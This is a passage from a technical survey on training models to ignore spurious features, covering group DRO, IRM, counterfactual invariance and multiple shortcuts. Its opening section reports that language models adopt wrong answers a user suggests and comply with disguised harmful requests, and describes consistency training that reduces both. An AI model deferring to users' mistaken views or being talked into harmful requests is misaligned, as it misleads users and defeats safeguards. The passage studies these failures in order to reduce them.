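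Chua and colleagues introduced the first method, in which the model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same response to the prompt with the cue. This requires the output to stay the same, and it uses no correct labels. The second method, activation consistency training, requires the model's internal activations to be similar for the two prompts over the text they share at the end. If the activations matched perfectly, the first word of the response would have the same probabilities with and without the cue. Later words could still differ, because the model can attend to the cue while writing.

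The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. Even a model that ignores the suggestion will sometimes choose that answer by mistake. The last column estimates such a model's score, assuming its ordinary errors are spread evenly over three wrong options.

| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency | If the cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
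| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 97 |

By this estimate, output consistency removed 30% to 45% of the cue's effect on questions from a different source than the training data, but the models remained far from invariant. Accuracy on questions without a cue mostly stayed the same or improved slightly, though it fell by about a point for Gemini.

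Using the model's own answers as targets seems to matter. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on responses from the much older GPT-3.5, it became more sycophantic (81.4% sycophancy avoidance) and its ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. The prompts contained the same kind of cues, so the damage probably came from the targets.

### Inside the network and at the output

Before training with activations, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching them would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with a cue and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. Overwriting every layer raised avoidance from 49% to 86%, almost exactly the rate estimated for a cue with no effect. Overwriting a single intermediate layer raised it only to 65%. Information about the user's opinion evidently reaches the answer by several routes, which also limits attention supervision in one layer.

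The two training methods also changed the network differently. Training for output consistency moved the activations for the two kinds of prompt further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Training for activation consistency did little to reduce the loss on the output tokens. A model can thus learn to rely less on a cue without representing the two prompts more similarly.

Training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to fulfil a harmful request, shows a risk of requiring consistency on a narrow set of examples. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. Every target was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would satisfy the requirement perfectly. Training for output consistency cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set.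 On another, it also cut the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Gemini answered, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the training data to help, much as the task loss rules out a classifier that gives every input the same label.

### Is a restriction necessary?

The results on attention and on answering before explaining support the earlier conclusion that "only" is too strong, because both methods changed how models behaved without ruling out the functions that use the shortcut. GPT-3's gains from explaining before answering are easier to reconcile with the thesis, because the explanation is part of the computation that produces the answer.

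A weaker claim still holds. To favour less reliance on a particular shortcut by design, training has to restrict the input-output map. Without such a restriction, a developer has to test whether training reduced that reliance, and in the experiments of Ross, Peters and Marasović, it often did not.

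## How do invariance requirements compare with other remedies for spurious correlations?

Labels alone cannot rule out a shortcut, so every remedy for spurious correlations needs extra information or an extra assumption. Mask-based invariance uses a mask and a rule for replacing what it covers. Other methods use group labels, data from several sources, a small balanced dataset or rewritten examples.

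### Group labels and environments

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, needs a group for every training example, usually defined by its label and whether the shortcut is present. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(f_\theta)$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right but every waterbird on land wrong. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so these errors barely affect the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead, so training has to reduce the loss on those 56 pictures.

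If the worst group has a low loss, any mixture of the same groups does too, so the guarantee covers a test set in which waterbirds on land are common. It doesn't cover a group without training examples, such as melanomas with a patch in the ISIC data. A large network might also memorise the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land and still use the background to classify new ones.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for a model whose final prediction rule is the best one in all of them at once. The practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty for each environment $e$:

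$$\min_\theta\sum_e\Big[L_e(f_\theta)+\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}L_e(\alpha f_\theta)\Big|_{\alpha=1}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the model's output. If the derivative is zero, making the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in any environment. A model that uses a shortcut that is more reliable in one hospital than in another usually violates this condition. But if every hospital uses patches in the same way, IRM does not penalize the model for relying on them.

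The penalty can also be hard to minimise. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate it for a single feature with weight $\beta$ and squared loss. If the feature has unit variance and correlation $c_e$ with the label, the penalty is the average of $\beta^2(\beta-c_e)^2$. Suppose the correlations in four environments average 0.70 and have a standard deviation of 0.03. The penalty is zero at $\beta=0$ and only 0.0004 at $\beta=0.7$, but it is 0.015 halfway between. To get from the shortcut at $\beta=0.7$ to $\beta=0$, gradient descent therefore has to pass through a point where the penalty is 34 times as high as at the start.

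### A balanced set or rewritten examples

Last-layer retraining starts with an ordinary trained network. It keeps everything up to the last layer fixed and refits that layer on a small set $B$ in which the shortcut and the label are independent:

$$\min_v\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(v\cdot h(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes, and $v$ contains the new layer's weights. If some features describe the lesion and others the patch, the new layer can give the patch features zero weight. Fitting this layer takes little computation, but the method fails if the network has mixed lesion and patch information in the same features. Replacing $x$ with $x'$ changes the output by $v\cdot(h(x')-h(x))$, and there may be no useful $v$ that makes this change zero for every patch. For skin lesions, the balanced set would also have to include melanomas with patches.

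With counterfactually edited data, people rewrite training examples and the model trains on both versions:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_n),\tilde y_n\big)\Big]$$

An editor can change the shortcut and keep the label, as in mask-based training, or change the core features so that the label flips. For example, changing "The Mexican food was delicious" to "The Mexican food was bland" flips the label from positive to negative and marks the replaced word as the core feature. Every unchanged word now appears once with each label, so "Mexican" no longer predicts the sentiment of these sentences.

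### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition that does not depend on how anyone edits the data. Let $Z$ be a property that should not affect the prediction, such as the presence of a patch. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had been the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

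$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all }z,z'$$

except in cases with zero probability. This is the invariance requirement from earlier, with zero tolerance and with the counterfactual versions of the input as the replacement set.

Veitch and colleagues mainly use examples from text, where $Z$ can affect many parts of the input at once. Suppose a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment should not matter. They divide the text into three parts by cause and effect. Sentiment might not influence the topic. It does influence the adjectives, but these might not affect the votes. An enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so detail depends on sentiment and affects the votes. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part that sentiment does not influence.

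Ordinary data doesn't include both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ for the same review, so we cannot check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a statistical condition that every invariant predictor must meet. Using this condition requires knowing $Z$, or a stand-in for it, for each training example.

### Why the direction of causation matters

The condition depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. When the label is readers' votes on a review, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. A film's star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer then writes down, so Veitch and colleagues treat that label as a cause of the text. The condition also depends on why $Z$ and the label are associated. They may have a common cause, or the rule for collecting the data may have selected certain combinations of the two.

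| Causal direction | Source of the association | Condition on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Either | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |
| Input causes label | Common cause only | $f(X)\perp Z$ |
| Input causes label | Selection only, purely spurious | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\mid Y$ means "among examples with the same label". An association is purely spurious if, given $Z$ and the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

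Skin cancer causes the appearance of a lesion, so the first row applies to the ISIC photographs. All the lesions photographed with patches are benign, so a perfect classifier would flag none of those photographs, but it would flag about 19% of the photographs without patches. Its predictions would therefore be statistically dependent on the presence of a patch, and a penalty that enforced independence would push training away from the correct answers. Among benign lesions, though, its predictions would be the same with and without a patch.

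When the label is whether a review gets helpful votes, it can be a mistake to require predictions to be independent of sentiment among examples with the same label. Suppose half of all reviews are informative and, independently, half are of books. Book reviews are always positive and always get helpful votes, while reviews of other products are always negative and get helpful votes only if they are informative. Among the helpful reviews, every negative one is informative but only half of the positive ones are. A predictor that uses only informativeness is invariant to sentiment, but its predictions would violate the same-label condition because they depend statistically on sentiment among helpful reviews. Over all reviews, its predictions are independent of sentiment, as the second row requires.

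To enforce the conditions, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. The marginal penalty compares all predictions with $Z=0$ and $Z=1$, and the conditional penalty makes the comparison separately for each label:

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_y\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid Z{=}0,y),\,P(f\mid Z{=}1,y)\big)$$

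Both penalties restrict the input-output map, but less strictly than the definition does, because they compare distributions rather than individual predictions. Suppose half of all reviews use British spelling, regardless of sentiment or label. A model could predict "helpful" for positive reviews with British spelling and negative reviews with American spelling. Half of its predictions are "helpful" in every group, so both penalties are zero, yet changing the sentiment flips every prediction. The task loss discourages this rule because it doesn't help predict the label, but a model's predictions could still depend weakly on a rule of this kind.

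Another gap appears in the ISIC data, where no malignant photograph has a patch. The conditional penalty therefore cannot compare malignant photographs with and without patches, so it would not penalize a classifier that misses only melanomas with patches.

### Testing the two penalties

In one experiment with BERT, Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews and making the suffix correlate with the rating. Swapping the suffixes gives exact counterfactuals. The conditional penalty, which fits the causal direction here, reduced the share of predictions that flipped after a swap to 1.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the share was 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell.

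In experiments on real reviews, sentiment was treated as the shortcut, and the models were tested by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict helpful votes, and in the other the label causes the text. On both, the penalty that matched the task made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the second task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swaps than they were with no penalty. So a penalty on the outputs can increase reliance on a shortcut if it enforces the wrong condition.

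The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and label changed. On helpful votes, the ordinary model did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. On MNLI, where negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction", the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal one did not. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label.

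### When invariance carries over to new data

A model that ignores the patch may still do poorly at a new clinic. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best one on new data if the causal structure is the same, each label is as common as before, and the data differ, if at all, only in the common causes or selection that link $Z$ to the label. If the input causes the label, they also assume a purely spurious association and, where there is a common cause, that its effect on the label simply adds to the input's effect.

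The proof is short when the label causes the input. Let $u$ be the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(u\mid y')\,P(y')}$$

A change in how often patches accompany benign lesions affects neither $P(u\mid y)$ nor $P(y)$, so the best prediction from $u$ stays the same.

The assumption about label frequencies often fails in medicine. If only 2% of the lesions at a clinic are malignant, compared with 10.5% in ISIC, a lesion with a 30% probability of malignancy in ISIC has about a 7% probability at the clinic. The invariant model would still rank lesions correctly, but someone would have to adjust its probabilities.

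The best invariant predictor may also not be the best predictor overall. Veitch and colleagues give an example where the input is 1 only if both the label and $Z$ are 1. An input of 1 therefore proves that the label is 1 in any setting, but an invariant predictor cannot use the input because it depends on $Z$. They show that invariance gives the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ in the training data occurs with more than one label. The ISIC patches do not meet the second condition.

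### Editing the marked region as a counterfactual

Editing a marked region is one way to produce $X(z')$. Veitch and colleagues point out that training on pairs of original and counterfactual inputs enforces invariance directly and so avoids the gap between distributions and individual predictions. This training also removes the need to choose between the marginal and conditional penalties. Editing can also create combinations missing from the data, such as a melanoma with a patch beside it.

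An edit is only an approximation, however. Let $\tilde x$ be the edited photograph and $X(z')$ the true counterfactual. Then

$$|f(X(z'))-f(x)|\;\le\;|f(\tilde x)-f(x)|+|f(X(z'))-f(\tilde x)|$$

Training reduces the first term on the right. The second term is how much the model's output differs between the edited image and a real one. If training brings the first term down to 0.02, but the output differs by 0.3 between a grey square and real skin, removing a real patch could still change the prediction by up to 0.32.

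Treating a crude edit as a counterfactual therefore requires three assumptions. The first is that the property affects only the marked region, an assumption that fails if a bright patch also changes the camera's colour balance. The second is that the region contains nothing relevant to the diagnosis. The third is that the model responds to the fill-in as it would to a natural image, or that the fill-ins are varied enough that their artefacts don't matter.

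Text is harder to edit. Swapping adjectives, as in the experiments, leaves a review's length unchanged, although the writer's enthusiasm may have made it longer. A model that passes this test could therefore still use length as a sign of sentiment. Veitch and colleagues also cite Huang, Liu and Bowman, who found that models trained on counterfactually edited SNLI examples generalised no better than models trained on unedited ones.

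The following table compares the methods.

| Method | Extra information | What it constrains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group for every example | Loss of the worst group | Groups without training data |
| IRM | Several environments | Best scaling of the output in each environment | Shortcuts that are equally reliable everywhere |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | The last layer | Shortcuts mixed into the core features |
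| Counterfactually edited data | Rewritten examples | Predictions on both versions | Differences that the editors did not vary |
| MMD penalties | $Z$ for every example, and the causal direction | Distributions of predictions | Individual changes that cancel out |
| Mask-based invariance | Masks and a replacement rule | Each prediction under replacement | Shortcuts outside the mask, and unrealistic edits |

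### Penalties without a target

A general penalty on a model's weights needs none of this information. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested whether such penalties remove shortcuts. Their model is linear and has three kinds of input: concepts known to cause the label, concepts that cause it but that nobody has identified as causes, and shortcuts. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, and L2 penalises their squares. EYE combines the two and favours the known concepts.

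One of their artificial datasets shows how L1 can choose the wrong feature. The label and shortcut are

$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2,\qquad S=-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known concepts and $U_1$ and $U_2$ unknown ones. A model can fit the training data perfectly with $4C_1+S$. This uses a weight of 1 on the shortcut instead of weights of 1 and 2 on the unknown concepts, so L1 favours it. The shortcut is still cheaper after standardising the inputs, at about 2.3 against 3. In the experiment, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut and suppressed the real causes.

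Another test varied the correlation between an unknown concept and the shortcut during training, then made the shortcut random in the test data. The table shows the test mean squared error.

| Training correlation | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
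| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE became much worse than no penalty as the correlation rose. L1 helped in every row except the last.

The results for L2 conflict with a proposition in the same paper that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. The proof shows only that L2 shrinks the weights on certain combinations of features. If an unknown concept has a true weight of 1 and the shortcut is an almost exact copy of it, ordinary regression can give the concept a weight of 1 and the shortcut 0, while L2 gives each about 0.5.

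The causal-effect penalty worked every time because it is larger for features with a smaller estimated effect on the label. But Hong and colleagues set these estimates by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which makes the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times as heavy. To do this, they had to know which feature was the shortcut, which is the same information a mask gives. The experiment therefore supports targeted penalties but doesn't show that the shortcut can be found automatically.

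On real data, the general penalties reduced reliance on colour in images of digits when their strength was well chosen. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on negation words also made the model worse at predicting the label. Small neural networks were harder to correct than linear models, even when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts.

### Shortcuts that no pixel mask can isolate

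*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes a method, SITAR, for shortcuts such as a tint over the whole image or a person's apparent gender. SITAR compresses each image into a short list of numbers, $h$, using a network that encourages each number to describe a separate property. If one number describes the tint, SITAR can vary it without changing the others.

Nobody labels the shortcut. SITAR computes the absolute correlation $v_i$ between each number and the label, and assumes that shortcuts have the highest correlations. During training, it adds noise in proportion to $v_i$. It then requires the correct label from the noisy version $\bar h$ and penalises any difference from the output without noise. For small noise, this penalty is approximately

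$$\mathbb E\,\|f(\bar h)-f(h)\|^2\;\approx\;\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\Big\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise. The derivatives make up the Jacobian, so this is a gradient penalty that is strongest on the suspected shortcuts. It is also an average invariance requirement whose replacement set consists of changes to the image's properties instead of its pixels.

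Pal and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits. The task is to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a model that ignores colour can reach about 75% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the link between colour and label is reversed.

| Share of training images where colour matches the label | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
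|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8 | 66.7 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| SITAR | 69.9 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Two methods that reweight training examples also fell to zero in the last column because they had no counterexamples to reweight. Adding the same amount of noise to every number did not help. SITAR also did not help when a single number mixed several properties.

The assumption about correlations suits these images because one number describes the colour, while the digit's shape depends on many numbers that each correlate only weakly with the label. In the ISIC data, however, the correlation between having a patch and being benign is only about 0.31, because half of the benign photographs have no patch. A good measure of the lesion's border could easily correlate more strongly with the diagnosis, and SITAR would then add more noise to the border than to the patch.

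SITAR's results on photographs were mixed. When every training image contained the shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% for recognising blond hair, where the shortcut was gender, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds, which is still worse than guessing. The shortcut in Waterbirds is the background, which is hard to describe with a few separate numbers but easy to mask. Starting from a pretrained network's features and including some counterexamples raised the Waterbirds result to 87.3%, close to the 86.7% of a reweighting method. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 2.1 points.

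### What invariance objectives select

Objectives with the same purpose can leave different amounts of reliance on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues explain some of these differences with a model in which the weight on a feature is a product of two parameters, $\beta=w\theta$, as in a network with two layers. After training, the size of the weight is

$$|\beta|=\frac{\big[\,|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\big]_+}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

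Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ is the weight decay, and $m$ is the curvature of the task loss. The brackets turn negative values into zero. $\lambda_2$ is the strength of a penalty on $w^2$, and $\lambda_4$ is the strength of a penalty on $\beta^2$.

With $a=0.7$, $\mu=0.2$ and $m=\gamma=1$, the shortcut's weight is 0.5 without either penalty. A penalty on $w^2$ reduces it to zero at $\lambda_2=2.25$. A penalty on $\beta^2$ reduces it to 0.05 at $\lambda_4=9$ but never to zero, because $\beta^2$ is tiny when $w$ and $\theta$ are both small. Wang and colleagues show that matching the average internal features across environments acts like the penalty on $w^2$. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, acts like the penalty on $\beta^2$ if a model that does not use the feature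 would have the same loss in every environment.

Group DRO gives different results again because of how its groups are chosen. Wang and colleagues use the environments as groups, and in their image experiment the shortcut has a correlation of at least 0.66 with the label in every environment. Using the shortcut therefore improves predictions even in the worst environment. In the simple model, focusing on that environment lowers the shortcut's weight only from 0.50 to 0.46. Groups defined by both label and shortcut would include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

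The image experiment uses handwritten digits with a bright marker in one corner. Wang and colleagues measure how much a model relies on the marker by switching it on and off in each image, then divide by the same measure for a model trained the ordinary way. They also report AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The marker's link to the label is reversed in the test images. Because some labels are flipped, even a perfect digit classifier would reach an AUC of only about 0.75.

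| Training environments | Objective | Reliance on marker | AUC for the true digit class | AUC on test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits in each | Ordinary | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same digits in each | Feature matching | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same digits in each | V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different digits in each | Ordinary | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different digits in each | V-REx | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

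These are selected points from a scan over penalty strengths, and the useful strengths differed by orders of magnitude between methods. Choosing a penalty strength without the reversed test data would be harder.

When all four environments contained the same digit images, several objectives almost eliminated reliance on the marker while preserving digit recognition. When each environment contained different images, reducing reliance on the marker tended to make digit recognition worse, even though the digit classes were equally common in every environment. This may be partly because each environment had only a quarter as many images. But the penalties also respond to any difference between environments, including chance differences in handwriting. Adding or removing the marker in a single image avoids that problem because both versions contain the same digit.

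## When is ignoring the marked features the wrong requirement?

A model can satisfy an invariance requirement exactly and still fail its users. Better training does not help in such cases, because either the annotator asked for the wrong thing or the edits do not express the request correctly.

### A feature that copies the marked one

Suppose the clinic that photographed the benign lesions used coloured patches and bluish lighting. Every benign training photograph has both, and every malignant one has neither. An annotator marks the patch, $s$, but not the lighting, $t$. The table compares a rule that uses only the patch with one that uses only the lighting.

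| Photograph | $s$ | $t$ | Correct answer | "Benign if $s=1$" | "Benign if $t=1$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, benign | 1 | 1 | benign | benign | benign |
| Training, malignant | 0 | 0 | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| Benign, patch edited out | 0 | 1 | benign | malignant | benign |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 1 | 0 | malignant | benign | malignant |
| New clinic, malignant, blue light | 0 | 1 | malignant | malignant | benign |
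| New clinic, benign, white light | 0 | 0 | benign | malignant | malignant |

The patch rule fails on both edited photographs. The lighting rule gets both right and does not rely on the patch at all, but it misdiagnoses both lesions at the new clinic.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that this kind of substitution can be exact in linear regression. In their setup, the other features $z$ fully determine the spurious one, so $s=\beta\cdot z$. A model with weights $\theta$ on $z$ and $w$ on $s$ then predicts

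$$\theta\cdot z+ws=(\theta+w\beta)\cdot z$$

The right-hand side does not contain $s$. If someone trains a second model, which never receives $s$, to copy the first model's predictions on enough unlabelled data, the second model makes the same predictions everywhere, including the same mistakes. Khani and Liang recommend this procedure because it preserves accuracy that removing $s$ would lose.

With neural networks, the copy was less exact. One task was to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Overall accuracy was 83.5% for the original model and 83.2% for the copy without earrings as an input. For people with earrings but no lipstick, accuracy was 33.3% for the original and 58.7% for the copy.

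The best reply to the proxy problem is to ask why $t$ accompanies $s$. If the patch reflects blue light onto the skin, then both the true counterfactual of Veitch and colleagues and a realistic edit would change the light as well. If the clinic causes both the patch and the blue light, a photograph without the patch would still have blue light. In that case, the annotator has to mark the lighting separately or require invariance to the clinic.

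### Several shortcuts at once

Marking one shortcut can also make a model perform worse when a different shortcut is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a dataset called UrbanCars. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car's type 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

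The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. Group DRO received labels for one shortcut or both.

| Training | Familiar data | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
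| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

With background labels alone, accuracy fell by 17 points on images where only the object was misleading, but rose by 11 points on images where both the object and the background were. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would therefore show an improvement.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how both can happen, using a linear model with independent cues. Suppose the core features point to the correct label with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$. After training on edits that randomise the marked shortcuts, the model adds up the log-odds of the remaining cues. If the core features point the right way, its answer is correct when

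$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}-\sum_{j\ \text{misleads}}\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}>0$$

where the sums run over the unmarked shortcuts.

For example, suppose the lesion and the patch each point to the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and ruler markings do so 95% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.2, 2.2 and 2.9. If only the ruler markings mislead, the total is $2.2+2.2-2.9=1.5$ and the diagnosis is right. If an annotator then marks the patch, so the model ignores it, the total falls to $2.2-2.9=-0.7$ and the diagnosis is wrong. If the patch and ruler markings both mislead, marking the patch raises the total from $-2.9$ to $-0.7$, but the diagnosis is still wrong.

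In this example, the model gives the ruler markings the same weight as before, but no longer uses the patch that overrode their effect. Khani and Liang show that the weight on the remaining shortcut can also grow. Suppose one core feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 in the only training example, whose target is 2. The solution with the smallest weights gives each of them $2/3$. If one shortcut is removed, the other two features get a weight of 1 each. Either mechanism could produce the UrbanCars results.

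Alavi found the same pattern by precisely editing photographs of birds with a misleading background and a stock-photo watermark. On images where only the watermark was misleading, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising both the background and the watermark raised it to 98.2%.

Redundant shortcuts are also harder to detect. In another experiment, with eight artificial shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the predicted class because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changes in the predicted class found no shortcut in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the logit found all eight.

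Annotators do not always have to mark every shortcut. In Alavi's model, the core features decide every case if their log-odds exceed the combined log-odds of all unmarked shortcuts. A lesion cue that is right 90% of the time (log-odds 2.2) therefore outweighs one unmarked shortcut that is right 80% of the time (1.4), but not two (2.8). It makes sense to mark the strongest shortcuts first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, warn that removing a weak shortcut could push a model towards a stronger one, though they infer this from models trained with different combinations of shortcuts.

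If the types of shortcut are known, the Last Layer Ensemble of Li and colleagues is an alternative. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edit, and another classifier weights the layers for each image. In the table, it did best when the background or both shortcuts were misleading, and came a close second when only the object was. Unknown shortcuts remain a problem in training, and also in testing, because the usual evaluations check only for specific known ones (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

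### Words that matter only in context

Language models often treat "not" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another. If an annotator marks the word as a shortcut and the model learns to ignore it, the model can't distinguish "The differential will not grow" from "The differential will also grow".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features of this kind from irrelevant ones by asking how the correct label would change:

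- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. A negation word has high necessity but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in replacements and then labelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. These numbers are rough because they used only 20 examples.

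If necessity is 0.8, a fully invariant model gives the wrong answer at least 40% of the time across all pairs. The original and edited sentences have different labels in 80% of pairs, and a model that gives both the same answer gets at least one wrong in each of those pairs.

Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses each type of feature. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier to detect the feature in the internal representation of RoBERTa-large, a language model, and removed the direction the classifier used. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they had added to training examples so that it predicted the label. Removing it had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on examples with high overlap where the first sentence does not imply the second. Removing negation also reduced accuracy, but later and more suddenly. This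 procedure tests invariance only indirectly, because it edits the representation and does not compare outputs. Still, the punctuation result suggests that the drops in accuracy were not simply a result of deleting directions.

Balancing the data did not make models invariant to word overlap either. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on high-overlap examples and another on low-overlap examples, with all labels equally common. The high-overlap model did poorly on low-overlap examples, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups can require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may require knowing that "cold for the whole week" means "cold for the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. When they ran the same test with punctuation, accuracy barely differed between groups.

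Context also makes these features difficult to test. Changing a director's name shows whether a model relies on it, but even a good model's output should change when "not" is removed. Testers instead keep the feature and change the context, which can add new difficulties. On examples where two sentences share many words but the first doesn't imply the second, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the sentences came from its usual dataset and 56.2% on HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in that dataset.

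*Counterfactual invariance* is therefore the wrong goal for negation, and so is requiring that no single word predict the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this second goal with the causal view of spurious correlation. A better requirement is that the model label a sentence correctly both with and without "not". This penalises a model for ignoring the word as well as for answering from it alone.

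### Useful features and forbidden ones

Suppose annotators mark everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, but sun damage on the surrounding skin is real evidence of cancer risk. A model that uses only the lesion is right for 80% of patients, and one that also uses the surrounding skin is right for 90%, at every clinic. Requiring invariance to the surrounding skin then causes 100 extra errors per 1,000 patients and prevents none.

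The answer changes if the association is less stable. Say the second model's accuracy falls to 60% at clinics where the association breaks down. If a share $q$ of patients attend such clinics, invariance gives better average accuracy when

$$90(1-q)+60q<80$$

which means $q>1/3$. The requirement therefore depends on a forecast about where people will use the model, which a mask does not record.

In an extreme case of this trade-off, Alavi trained models to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcuts, each right 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on familiar data but 0% on the worst group. Training on edits of all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73% accuracy. Whether the second model is better depends on how often the shortcuts will be wrong when it is used.

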